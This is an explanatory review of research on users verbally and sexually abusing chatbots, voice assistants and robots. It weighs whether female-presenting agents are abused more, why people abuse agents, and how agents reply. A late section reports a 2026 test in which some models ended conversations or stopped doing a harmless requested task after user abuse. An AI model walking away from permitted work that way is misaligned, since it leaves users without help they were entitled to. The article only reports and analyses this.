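None of these counts measures abuse in ordinary use of a current assistant. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test models, which attracts jailbreaks and provocative prompts, and the models they tested in 2023 are now long outdated. Better models might frustrate people less, but longer and more personal conversations might create more opportunities for abuse. The data also have no user identifiers, so 1 per cent of messages could come from a handful of persistent users or from a large minority who were each abusive once. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure what gender, if any, people saw in the models, so their audit can't show whether female agents are abused more.

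Companies have the logs needed to measure how often people abuse their assistants, but there seems to be no recent published rate for Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT. According to the UTS article, the Brazilian bank Bradesco reported that its feminised chatbot received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. This figure is hard to interpret without the total number of messages. It would be nearly one message in ten if customers sent a million that year, and about one in a thousand if they sent a hundred million. Zeng and colleagues propose repeating their audit on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, which would at least show how people treat an assistant when they aren't comparing it with others.

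## Are female-presenting agents and robots abused more?

Much of the concern about abuse of assistants and chatbots rests on the belief that female ones get more of it. The main evidence comes from logs of older chatbots. Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, analysed conversations with nine of them. Six had a human-looking on-screen body, three male and three female. Two had no body, one presenting as male and the other as female. The ninth had a robot body.

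One study measured abuse with a purpose-built dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms. Users swore more at female-presenting chatbots, made more sexual remarks to them, both open and veiled, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. The chatbot's gender affected how users spoke more than what they spoke about. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, describe results in which a female chatbot, Kathy, received more comments on its looks, more swearing and more explicit sexual demands or offensive remarks than a chatbot with a male avatar.

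This is better evidence about sexual talk than about hostility. Many swear words are common in sexual talk, so a chatbot that gets more sexual requests will get more swear words too. Also, if the dictionary contained more insults for women than for men, it would catch more of the insults to female chatbots even if users insulted male and female chatbots equally often. Some of the insults may also have been jokes. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, point out that researchers can't tell a playful insult from a hostile one without context.

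### Where 18, 10 and 2 per cent came from

In the UTS article, Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment in which 18 per cent of users' interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male agent and 2 per cent for a robot without a gender. Vijeyarasa doesn't name the experiment, and the figures may be much older than 2023. Brahnam and De Angeli compared chatbots that included the same three types, and had already linked sex stereotypes to verbal abuse of machines in *Sex stereotypes and conversational agents* (2006). The resemblance isn't proof, but a 2023 publication may have quoted their results, much as recent articles repeat Brahnam's old range of 10 to 50 per cent for abuse in general.

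Whatever their source, the figures cover talk about sex, which isn't always abuse. By these figures, the male agent also got five times as much sexual talk as the robot. That gap of 8 percentage points is as large as the gap between the female and male agents, so looking human may matter as much as looking female. This fits another of the 2012 findings, that giving a chatbot a gender made users less restrained.

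The percentages are also hard to judge without the number of conversations. With 100 conversations per agent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8 points between the female and male agents about one time in ten, but with 1,000 it would almost never do so.

### Different scripts and different users

Chatbots with different genders usually have different scripts too, and the makers of some female chatbots wrote flirtatious lines for them. Ms Dewey, a virtual librarian that Microsoft used to promote its search engine from 2006 to 2009, made sexual jokes in response to some searches. Monique, a chatbot made by Conversive, answered repeated requests for sex with replies such as "Perhaps". A user who gets an ambiguous or encouraging answer is likely to carry on, which adds to the number of sexual messages in the logs. Some of those messages may therefore be a response to the script.

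Users also choose which chatbot to talk to. Fast Company Middle East reported an analysis of more than 40,000 social media profiles in which female profiles received, on average, over three times as many views as male ones. Female chatbots may also attract more visitors, including some who come for sexual talk.

Suppose that 10,000 people visit a website with one female and one male chatbot, and that 1,000 of them will talk about sex with whichever one they pick. If 700 of those 1,000 pick the female chatbot and the other 9,000 visitors split evenly, 13 per cent of the female chatbot's users will talk about sex, compared with 6 per cent of the male chatbot's. The female chatbot's owner has to deal with more sexual talk, even though its appearance made nobody behave worse than they would have with the male one.

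Sexual attraction could also explain the visitors' choice, without any contempt for women. If most visitors are men attracted to women, they will tend to pick the female chatbot for sexual talk. Researchers could test this by checking whether people attracted to men talk about sex just as much with male chatbots, but anonymous logs don't record users' sexual orientation.

The same problems affect Cercas Curry and colleagues' comparison of the three systems in their ConvAbuse collection. Alana had a female name and voice, ELIZA had only a female-sounding name, and CarbonBot had no gender markers. Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than each of the others. Since ELIZA also had a female-sounding name, they suggest that a name alone may not trigger strong stereotyping.

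That may be true, but the systems differed in much more than their names and voices. Alana chatted aloud with Alexa users in the United States in 2017 and 2018. ELIZA answered typed messages on the website of a Slovenian research institute between 2002 and 2007, and CarbonBot sold carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger in 2019 and 2020. People who want to chat with an experimental bot may behave differently from people thinking about their flights, regardless of how the bot sounds.

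The comparison also seems to be about the kinds of abuse each system received rather than the amount, because the sample sizes in the statistical tests roughly match the number of abusive ratings, not all ratings. ELIZA and CarbonBot got more attacks on their intelligence and more general abuse, but this is partly because a larger share of sexual and sexist remarks in Alana's abuse tends to leave a smaller share for other kinds. The tests also seem to treat several students' ratings of one message as separate pieces of evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

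Whether abuse is labelled sexist depends partly on the agent's gender. The sexist messages in the collection mostly used gendered slurs such as "bitch". A user who called a male-voiced system a bastard might be just as hostile, but the students would probably have labelled the message general abuse. The students also disagreed about whether sexual harassment is sexist by definition. Some thought it is, but only about 22 per cent of the messages labelled as sexual harassment were also labelled sexist.

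### Changing how the agent looks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by varying an agent's appearance. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022), a survey of chatbot research, describes a 2012 study by Silvervarg and colleagues that compared female, male and visually androgynous agents. Users abused the female agent most and the male agent least.

This order would make sense if looking more female attracts more abuse. But the androgynous agent's average could also fall midway between the other two without anyone reacting to its ambiguity, if half the users saw it as female, half saw it as male, and each group treated it accordingly. The female agent got more abuse than the male one either way, but it is unclear whether an ambiguous appearance protects an agent or just divides its users into two groups.

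The result also differs from the UTS figures, in which the robot got less sexual talk than even the male agent. Studies of agents "without a gender" may be measuring different things, since some use a robot and others use a human-looking character that could be a man or a woman.

People also often cite the classroom study by Veletsianos and colleagues. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, report that more than 38 per cent of the students in that study abused the agent, which would be about 23 of the 59. During a supervised lesson, students called it a whore, asked it for oral sex and asked whether it was a lesbian.

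The students used the agent's gender in their insults, but the study had no male agent for comparison. In 2009, De Angeli cited this study, among others, to support the view that harassment appears frequent whenever an agent has a human-like female body. That could be true even if male agents are harassed just as often.

### What people write about female-looking robots

Strait and her team study androids, which are robots built to look like particular people. Few members of the public meet one, so for a 2017 study the researchers analysed 2,000 online comments on 24 robots, half of them humanlike. They classed at least 40 per cent of the comments on female androids as abusive. Their definition of abuse covered gender stereotypes and sexual objectification as well as threats of physical harm, so a remark about how well a robot would do the housework could count.

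In the 2018 study, Strait and colleagues asked whether a robot's apparent race also matters. They collected YouTube comments on videos of three female androids, Bina48 (which looks Black), Nadine (White) and Yangyang (Asian), and of three famous women for comparison. Six assistants who didn't know the hypotheses marked a comment as dehumanising if it was objectifying, racist or abusive. The table gives the percentage of dehumanising comments, with the number of comments analysed in brackets.

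| Apparent race | Robot | Dehumanising, % | Woman | Dehumanising, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | 42 (90) | Beyoncé Knowles | 11 (181) |
| White | Nadine | 18 (162) | Cameron Diaz | 13 (122) |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36 (76) | Liu Wen | 17 (46) |

People dehumanised Bina48 and Yangyang about twice as often as Nadine. Comments on Bina48 were also more negative than those on Nadine, but comments on Yangyang were not. A search for hostile language alone would miss some dehumanising comments because they were cheerful. For example, one person called a robot cool and then asked whether it was possible to have sex with it.

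All three robots fared worse than the women, but the gap between Nadine and Diaz is small. Strait and colleagues report it as statistically significant, although a standard comparison of the two percentages, calculated from the table, suggests chance could easily explain it (p is roughly 0.3). The gap between Bina48 and Knowles is far too large to be due to chance.

This is one of the few studies of abuse with a human comparison group, but the women were celebrities, which made them a poor match for the robots. Strait and colleagues acknowledge that celebrities may attract more positive comments than other women. Popularity might also explain why the Black woman received the smallest share of dehumanising comments while the Black-looking robot received the largest. The two columns do not rise and fall together, as they would if people had simply treated each robot like the matching woman.

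The study used only one robot and one video for each apparent race, so anything unusual about Bina48 or its video could also have affected the results. The researchers had little choice, because they knew of only one android that looked Black. The only one that looked Brown, Ibn Sina, was male, and they left it out so that all the robots would be female. The study therefore can't show whether race and gender make each other's effects worse, which would require male and female robots of each apparent race.

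The comments also differ from the abuse in chatbot logs because people wrote them about a robot in a video, mostly for other viewers to read. Someone who makes a crude joke to an online audience might not say anything similar to the robot.

### An insult in a cathedral and violence on film

A few researchers have watched the public talk to a robot face to face. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025), in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describe three days with a talking robot head in a British cathedral. The robot had a machine-like face and a female-sounding voice. It surveyed visitors, answered questions about the building's history, and ended the conversation if people kept going off topic. Someone called it "a whore" after it ended a conversation with their group.

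The person probably chose that insult because of the robot's voice, since its face looked like a machine's. It is unclear whether the voice also made the person more likely to insult the robot. The robot had just refused to keep talking, which can annoy people whatever it sounds like, and there was no male voice for comparison. One remark in three days of field notes also can't show how common such insults are.

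Abuse can also affect which gender people give an agent. Strait and colleagues cite the 2012 chatbot study as observing that some users treated a genderless agent as female while abusing it. If that is common, researchers who classify agents by the gender users mention will find more abuse of "female" agents, even where the abuse came first. They can avoid this by comparing agents by assigned gender, or by asking users what gender they perceive before any abuse has happened.

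*Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* (Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues, 2022) studied how people react when they see someone attack a robot. Each of 417 people, mostly young adults, watched one of four 11-second videos in which a man shoved a victim against a table and then pretended to suffocate them with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot presented as male (Alejandro) or female (Alejandra).

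Viewers reported more distress and sympathy when the victim was female, and found the attack less amusing. They also felt more for the human victims than for the robots. The effect of the victim's gender did not differ significantly between humans and robots. Viewers seem to have carried their responses to human gender over to robots, which in this case meant more sympathy for the female robot.

The experiment included men, women, male robots and female robots, the four groups needed to compare gender differences among people with those among machines. The other studies of abuse described here lack at least one of these groups. But the experiment measured the feelings of people who only watched, so it is weak evidence of which robots people attack. Garcia Goo and colleagues suggest that people may take harm to male victims less seriously, which could make them more willing to attack a male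 robot. If so, female agents might be sexually harassed more while male robots are physically attacked more. The viewers' sympathy doesn't show that female robots are safe either, since the people who sympathise may not be the ones who attack.

### What a fair test would take

The older studies make it likely that female-presenting chatbots attract more sexual talk than male ones. They are much weaker evidence that people insult female chatbots more in other ways, or that gender explains the difference rather than the script or the choice of users. People don't seem to treat female agents worse in every respect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, which did vary the labels systematically, participants betrayed female-labelled bots less often than male-labelled ones.

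Language models should make this question easier to study, because researchers can give the same model a male or a female persona. Hausfeld and colleagues did this with personas named Johan and Johanna, but they measured pay rather than abuse. Neither the large audit of chats from 2023 nor the evaluation of companion apps compared how users treat male and female agents.

Differences in how often people abuse male and female versions of an agent are hard to detect, partly because abuse is rare. If 1 per cent of people abused the male version and 2 per cent abused the female version, researchers would need about 2,300 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. People who know that researchers will read their messages may also restrain themselves, which would make abuse rarer and increase the number of participants needed.

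Companies could run the test on their ordinary users. Google at one point assigned each device's assistant voice at random. It could learn whether a female voice attracts more abuse by comparing devices that started with a female voice to those that started with a male one, including devices whose owners later switched. But the companies that make the main assistants don't release customers' conversations, as Lima and Morisseau note.

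A company would also need human partners in the experiment to find out whether people treat female agents as they treat women. Customer-service chat would suit this well because customers often type to bots and employees in the same kind of window. The company could randomly show a male or female name for each bot or employee, tell customers whether they were talking to a person, and count the abuse in all four groups.

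## Why do people abuse agents, and who does it?

Sexism is only one possible reason why people abuse machines, even if female agents attract more sexual talk, as the older chatbot logs suggest. Researchers have proposed several other reasons, most of which would lead to a lot of abuse even if every agent had the same name and voice.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Would female agents get more abuse? |
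|---|---|---|
| Sexism carried over from human life | Users with sexist attitudes abuse agents more, especially female ones | Yes |
| General antisocial disposition | The people who abuse agents also abuse other people | Only if they also abuse women more than men |
| Disinhibition | Abuse rises when users face no consequences | Not by itself, but users might show sexism they normally hide |
| Denial of mind | Users who think an agent can't think or feel abuse it more | Only if people see less of a mind in female agents |
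| Frustration | Abuse follows errors and refusals | Not if male and female agents fail equally often and users forgive them equally |
| Testing the machine's limits | Abuse comes early and fades once the reactions are familiar | No |

Sexism carried over from how people treat women is the only explanation that predicts a difference in abuse between female and male agents without a further assumption. But such a difference wouldn't prove sexism, since a female agent might make more mistakes than a male one. It helps to look at who the abusers are and what provokes them.

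### Are they abusive to everyone?

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) compared how Twitter users wrote to robots with how they wrote the rest of the time. The robots were Bina48 and Sophia, which both look like women and had their own Twitter accounts. From about 1,650 tweets mentioning the robots, the researchers picked 20 users who had sent an abusive tweet and 20 who had sent a harmless one. They then collected 50 more tweets from each user, half from before the tweet at the robot and half from after it.

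Users who had abused a robot were abusive in 15 per cent of these other tweets, compared with 3 per cent for users who had not, a difference of about one standard deviation. Strait and colleagues conclude that abuse of robots is not necessarily widespread and depends partly on how antisocial a person is in general.

The researchers acknowledge that a bad mood could produce the same result. Fifty tweets might cover only a few days for a busy user, and someone who was furious that week may have lashed out at people and robots alike. Tweets from several months earlier would help show whether the user was usually abusive or just in a bad mood. They also don't mention excluding other tweets at the same robot from the sample, so a user who kept insulting Sophia may have raised the figure for "general" abuse. And the 20 abusive users varied a lot (the standard deviation was also 15 percentage points),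 so some of them were probably fairly civil elsewhere.

In *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2021) used a national survey of 645 people to study who swears and uses offensive words with chatbots. Men and younger people used such language more. Moral idealism, roughly the belief that people can always do right without hurting anyone, also helped explain who used it.

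But much of that language may not have been abuse of the chatbot. Park and colleagues found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words about ethnic groups, political parties and acquaintances they disliked. Someone who calls a colleague names while talking to a chatbot is confiding in it more than attacking it, so the survey is better evidence of who uses offensive language around chatbots than of who abuses them. The gap between men and women isn't a test of sexism either, because men might swear more at everything.

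### Does it matter that nobody stops them?

People who abused the robots Bina48 and Sophia wrote on the same website as those who were more polite to them, so the setting can't explain why the two groups behaved differently. It could still explain why people abuse machines as much as they do. Strait and colleagues cite the robot version of Milgram's experiment as evidence that people are more willing to abuse a robot than a person.

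People don't necessarily think abusing agents is acceptable. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how moral they considered the abuse of each. If people condemn the abuse of robots about as much as the abuse of humans, those who abuse robots may know it is wrong but do it because they face no consequences, as disinhibition predicts. But it is easy to condemn someone else's behavior in a video, and the people who condemn abuse may not be the ones who commit it.

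People can abuse agents even when others are present. In the classroom study by Veletsianos and colleagues, teenagers made obscene remarks to a teaching agent during a supervised lesson. The agent couldn't punish them or stop being their friend, and the presence of other pupils may have made the abuse more fun.

In *Escaping from children's abuse of social robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues studied a robot moving around a Japanese shopping mall, where children blocked its path, called it names, and sometimes kicked or hit it. Strait and colleagues take an estimate of 8 per cent for explicit physical abuse from this work. Brščić's team programmed the robot to avoid likely trouble by moving away from people under 1.4 metres tall and towards adults. Garcia Goo and colleagues report that children then abused it less often.

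This fits disinhibition, since children may behave better near adults. But a robot that moves away is also harder to hit, and a parent may pull a child back. To isolate the effect of being watched, researchers would need to vary whether an adult was nearby while keeping the robot within reach.

For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues watched a robot for 13 days and interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused it. Most said they enjoyed abusing it or were curious about how it would react. Most also saw it as humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

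Curiosity is a plausible motive because hitting an unfamiliar machine is one way to find out what it does. Adults may do something similar with words. In the 2023 chat logs that Zeng and colleagues analysed, attempts to get round a model's rules were most common in the first message, before the model had said anything that could annoy the user. But a sample of 23 children in one mall can't show how common the motive is, and a child caught kicking a robot may use "I wanted to see what it would do" as an excuse.

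People can abuse a humanlike machine out of curiosity or for enjoyment, reasons that have little to do with gender. This does not rule out sexism among adults.

### Do people abuse agents because they see no mind in them?

Psychologists who study violence call it "dehumanisation" when people see their victims as less able to think and feel, which makes it easier to hurt them. If the same happens with machines, we would expect people who see less of a mind in an agent to treat it worse.

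Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, ran an online experiment with a virtual robot. They varied how humanlike the robot was and tried to make some participants feel powerful, because feeling powerful can make people more likely to dehumanise others. The less mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they responded to it. How humanlike the robot was did not by itself predict aggression.

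Contrary to expectation, trying to make people feel powerful didn't reduce the mind they saw in the robot, and participants in that group were significantly less abusive to the less humanlike version. Dehumanising robots therefore seems to work differently from dehumanising people. It is also uncertain whether seeing less mind in a robot leads to abuse or results from it, because Keijsers and Bartneck measured perceived mind but did not manage to change it. The abuse could come first, since someone who has been rude to a robot has a motive to decide that it has no feelings.

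*Pay Them No Mind*, a later paper by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, found that attributing a mind to a robot did not make people less likely to mistreat it. About half of the children in the mall thought the robot noticed the abuse, which also counts against this explanation. Someone who wants a reaction may abuse a robot partly because they believe it can notice.

In *What's to bullying a bot?*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, an online chatbot. Users made more aggressive and more sexual comments when it behaved more like a human. Cleverbot has no woman's name or voice by default, so users seem to make sexual comments even when an agent isn't obviously female.

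This doesn't quite contradict the 2018 result, because an agent can sound human without convincing anyone that it has feelings. Keijsers and colleagues also warn that they didn't vary Cleverbot's behaviour, so they can't establish causation. Cleverbot learns its replies from what earlier users typed. A user who insults it may get back an insult that a person once wrote, so the abuse itself could make it seem more human. Long conversations also give users more chances to be rude and Cleverbot more chances to seem human, so any comparison of counts has to allow for conversation length.

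In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, De Angeli and Carpenter studied spontaneous conversations with chatbots and suggested that users insult a chatbot to set themselves apart from it, as a master might do with a slave. If so, a chatbot that claims to be human should get more abuse than one that says it is a machine. This would be easy to test with two versions of the same chatbot, but their analysis was preliminary and didn't test it.

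Denial of mind would explain a gender difference in abuse only if people saw less of a mind in female agents, and these results give little reason to expect that. In *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Bagchi, 2023), 64 participants rewarded and punished a robot that appeared either male or female while it solved equations and recognised emotions. They attributed about as much mind to both versions and punished them about equally.

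With 32 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest one. Punishing a robot at an experimenter's request is also quite different from abusing it. Bagchi did find that participants punished both versions significantly less when the robot recognised emotions than when it solved equations. Perhaps people expect a machine to be good at arithmetic and are less forgiving when it isn't.

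### What happens when the agent gets things wrong

Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, tested the effect of errors more directly. In their first experiment, 175 people used either a humanlike or a neutral chatbot, both working properly. The humanlike design did not increase frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors. People who became more frustrated were more aggressive, and impulsive people were more likely to become aggressive when frustrated.

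TU Dresden's account of the research, *Stupid computer!* (2024), reports that about 10 per cent of users were aggressive, so most put up with a failing chatbot without abusing it. This counts against explaining abuse by errors alone, but it is consistent with errors provoking people who are already quick to anger.

When things went wrong, the humanlike design directly increased frustration, perhaps because users expected more of the chatbot, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced frustration. Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words when the chatbot was more humanlike. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abuse machines mainly because they seem human, though the Cleverbot study included sexual comments as well as aggression.

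Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues returned to the question in *Artificial Normality* (2026). They argue that a minor error seems more normal in a humanlike agent, because people make mistakes too, and that users are then less likely to react badly. Two experiments generally supported this. Users may be more tolerant of a minor error from a humanlike agent but lose that tolerance after repeated failures. Together, the two papers at least suggest that users' reactions depend on the kind of error as well as on how humanlike the agent seems.

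Frustration could also explain why profanity and insults became more common as conversations went on in the 2023 chat logs. None of this tests whether people tolerate fewer mistakes from a woman's voice. The humanlike chatbot in the 2023 experiments had a gender, a name, a picture, a friendly manner and emojis, while the neutral one had none of these. Brendel and colleagues would have had to change only the gender to measure its effect.

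### Do sexist people abuse female agents more?

The most direct way to test whether sexism carries over to agents would be to measure users' sexist attitudes, give them a male or female agent, and see who abuses it. No published study seems to have done this. Pinelli and colleagues linked hostile sexism to the gender people thought would suit an agent, but their participants didn't interact with one, so the study couldn't measure abuse.

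Garcia Goo and colleagues showed participants videos of attacks on people and robots, and measured the participants' hostile sexism. Those who scored higher found the attack more amusing, felt less sympathy for the victim and saw the victim as colder and less likeable. But they also thought the victim was more able to feel, so a belief that the victim felt nothing can't explain why they felt less sympathy. This is further evidence against denial of mind as a general explanation for abuse.

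The link with sexism supports only limited conclusions. These correlations cover male and female victims together, so they can't show that sexist viewers were especially callous about female ones. Viewers who supported social hierarchies showed much the same pattern, which suggests that the sexism questionnaire may partly have measured a broader callousness. The participants were also watching abuse rather than committing it.

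Men who saw the robot attacked were more amused than men who saw a human attacked, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The other participants, mostly women, showed no such difference. This difference may reflect men's attitudes to robots, or what they are willing to admit to finding funny, but the robot was presented as male in half of the robot videos.

Strait and colleagues could have used their Twitter data for a better test, but they counted sexist, racist, violent and merely offensive tweets together as abuse. If they had counted sexist tweets separately, they could have checked whether the people who sent sexist remarks to Sophia also sent them to women. A user who made sexist remarks to both but was otherwise polite would be good evidence of carried-over sexism, while one who was equally abusive to men, women and robots would better fit a general antisocial disposition. They would also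 have needed a male-looking robot to find out whether sexist users single out female ones.

To test this directly, researchers could measure participants' hostile sexism some weeks before the experiment, so that they don't connect the questionnaire with the agent, and then randomly assign them a male or female version of an otherwise identical chatbot. If hostile sexism had a correlation of 0.2 with abuse of the female version and none with abuse of the male one, the study would need about 770 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would probably need more, because most participants wouldn't be abusive at all. A sample of that size is feasible online, so it is rather disappointing that no such study exists.

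### Explanations that can be true together

Two of the explanations, curiosity and the belief that agents have no mind, are hard to reconcile. A child who kicks a robot to see whether it minds must think that it might, while someone who believes it has no mind should expect no interesting response. The explanations may apply to different people, or to the same person before and after the novelty wears off.

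The other explanations are easier to combine. The experiments by Brendel and colleagues already combine frustration and disposition, since errors led to more aggression in impulsive people. Disinhibition could then explain why those people insult a chatbot when they would not insult a shop assistant.

Sexism could affect which insults users choose, and it might also affect how soon they become abusive. For example, a customer angry about a failed booking might pick a sexual insult because the assistant sounds like a woman. If sexism affects only the choice of insult, male and female assistants that fail equally often would get the same number of insults, but worded differently. If sexist users also lose their temper sooner with a female voice, the female assistant would get more insults as well as more sexist ones. Researchers could test this by having both assistants make the same errors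 in the same order, then recording how many errors each user tolerates before the first insult and what that insult is.

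## How should an agent answer sexist abuse?

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo*, recorded how the assistants and chatbots of the time answered sexual harassment. They condensed sexually explicit messages that customers had sent to the researchers' own chatbot into 35 prompts in four categories: questions about gender and sexuality ("What is your gender?"), sexual comments ("I love watching porn"), sexualised insults ("You stupid bitch") and sexual demands ("Will you have sex with me").

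The researchers tried the prompts on Alexa, Siri, Google's assistant and Cortana, on older chatbots that follow hand-written rules, and on newer ones trained on conversations. For comparison, they added several sex chatbots, whose replies an ordinary assistant ought to avoid. They collected 689 replies.

The commercial assistants often answered questions about their gender directly, but they mostly met sexual comments, insults and demands with search results, silence or a statement that they didn't know. Siri, however, usually told users off for sexualised insults. Those replies are very different from "I'd blush if I could", so Apple may already have rewritten some replies after the Quartz test. The rule-based chatbots gave more varied replies and often deflected. The trained chatbots mostly produced nonsense, but some of their replies were insults and others seemed flirtatious.

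Cercas Curry and Rieser tested whether bad training data makes chatbots seem to flirt by training one on 20,000 Reddit exchanges with the profanity filtered out. It still seemed to flirt. When asked about the size of its breasts, it replied, "How about you ask me?" They concluded that the cause lay less in the data than in how people interpret a reply in context. This is plausible, because a clumsy but innocent sentence can sound coy after a sexual question. But the experiment doesn't rule out the data as a cause, because filtering out profanity doesn't remove flirting.

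UNESCO criticised assistants in 2019 for tolerating abuse, and Siri's replies later became a little firmer. Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021) report in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* that by November 2020, one of Siri's two replies to being told to fuck off or called stupid was "I won't respond to that".

Today's language models differ widely in how they react to abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* tested eight models in July 2026. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese, in which a user asked for help with something harmless and became more abusive over five messages. The table describes the replies to the last message, as percentages of each model's 48 conversations.

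| Model | Ended the exchange for good | Still did some of the work | Objected to the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 33 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 23 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 79 | 75 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 92 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 98 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually objected and carried on helping. The two Claude models mostly stopped working but always offered to help later. Gemini often closed the conversation without mentioning the abuse. The user's messages contained general insults rather than sexual harassment, and the models had no voice or female persona, so the test can't show how current assistants answer a sexist remark. The researchers also didn't record whether a model apologised or joked, which makes comparison with the 2018 replies difficult.

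### What the replies are for

The examples in this table are replies that researchers recorded or wrote for experiments.

| Reply | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or avoiding | "I won't respond to that" | Drop the topic without an argument |
| Changing the subject | "So, who's your favorite musician?" | Give the user something else to talk about |
| Joking | "Dirt, grime" (to a user who asked for dirty talk) | Refuse while keeping the mood light |
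| Showing empathy | "You must be frustrated. I'm so sorry" | Calm the user, or make them feel guilty |
| Giving a reason | "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots" | Correct a sexist claim |
| Rebuking | "I don't think we should be talking about that" | Make clear that the remark is unacceptable |
| Counterattacking | "No! You are an idiot" | Turn the insult back on the user |
| Ending the conversation | "I will leave the conversation here" | Deny the user a target |

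Several of these responses can reinforce a stereotype when they come from an agent with a female persona. Cercas Curry and Rieser describe Sheryl Brahnam's argument that an agent plays the victim when it complies, plays the bitch when it retaliates, and plays innocent when it doesn't recognise the abuse.

People who recommend one reply over another may mean that it seems appropriate to users or onlookers, that it stops the abuse, or that it changes people's attitudes to women. A joke could seem appropriate and still encourage the user to try again, while a rebuke could fail to stop the user but influence someone else who heard it.

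### Which replies seem appropriate?

For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser collected 2,441 such replies using a longer list of prompts, then asked 472 online workers how acceptable each reply would be in a workplace. This is the same study as *Let's Change the Subject*, which estimated how often customers were abusive.

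Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not answering scored 0.45 and rebukes 0.42, while flirting and retaliation scored lowest at 0.34. The commercial assistants rarely refused politely. Cortana did so 17 per cent of the time and Alexa only 2 per cent. The best-rated system, a chatbot for English learners called Alley, refused politely 31 per cent of the time.

Flirting and retaliation scored low partly because of how the study filtered its raters. Cercas Curry and Rieser excluded anyone who usually gave high ratings to the sex chatbots, in order to remove careless or unsuitable raters. Those chatbots mostly flirted with or insulted the user, so the exclusion removed many of the people who might have approved of such replies. This matters less for the ranking of polite refusals and rebukes.

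Ratings also varied with the raters' age and the type of abuse. People aged 45 and over rated jokes at 0.31, while every younger group rated them above 0.42. Rebukes ranked third as replies to sexualised insults but eighth as replies to questions about gender and sexuality, many of which may have seemed harmless. Men and women ranked the replies similarly, although that part of the analysis included only 60 women.

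The change in the ranking of rebukes bears on the common objection that telling users off will alienate them. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) cites earlier research in which people liked a robot less when it refused a request more harshly than the request deserved. This suggests that users dislike disproportionate rebukes more than rebukes in general. An agent will annoy people if it lectures someone for asking whether it is a woman, but may not if it objects to "You stupid bitch".

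Winkle and colleagues report that people in an experiment by Jackson and colleagues found it more acceptable for male robots to refuse commands than for female ones, and more acceptable for a robot to challenge a man's behaviour than a woman's. A company that gives a female assistant firmer replies might therefore lose some users who would accept the same replies from a male one, but keeping the replies meek for that reason would give in to the stereotype.

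De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2024), in *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?*, tested wording and tone of voice with 11 women and 11 men. For each of four assistants, the evaluators chose between three of its real replies and three written by the researchers, and they mostly preferred the researchers' replies. When a user asked the agent to take off its clothes, women favoured "Your behavior is entirely unacceptable; what you are doing is called sexual harassment," while men tended to prefer "I'm digital."

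The evaluators then heard the most popular replies in a neutral, an angry and an assertive voice. For each reply, between 73 and 100 per cent of the men and of the women chose the assertive voice. With 11 people per group, one person's choice accounts for 9 percentage points, so the differences between men and women are only suggestive, but the preference for an assertive tone is much clearer. All the voices were female, so the evaluators at least didn't object to a female agent speaking firmly.

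The people in these studies judged replies to other people's abuse of an agent. Their judgments are useful to a company worried about its reputation, but someone who enjoys harassing a chatbot may react differently.

### Which replies stop the abuse?

Researchers at first studied this question indirectly, by measuring how abusers felt after the agent replied. *Empathy Is All You Need* (Chin, Molefi and Yi, 2020) compared agents that avoided the issue, showed empathy or counterattacked. Participants insulted the agents and then reported their emotions. They felt more guilt and less anger with the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. The researchers were interested in guilt and shame because both can precede a change in behaviour. Chin and Yi (2022) also measured such emotions in a test of empathetic voice assistants with 98 people.

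However, guilt in a laboratory doesn't show that people would stop abusing an agent. Participants in these experiments insult the agent because a researcher has told them to, which may be why they feel bad when it responds kindly. Someone who chose to be abusive might enjoy hearing the agent say it feels terrible.

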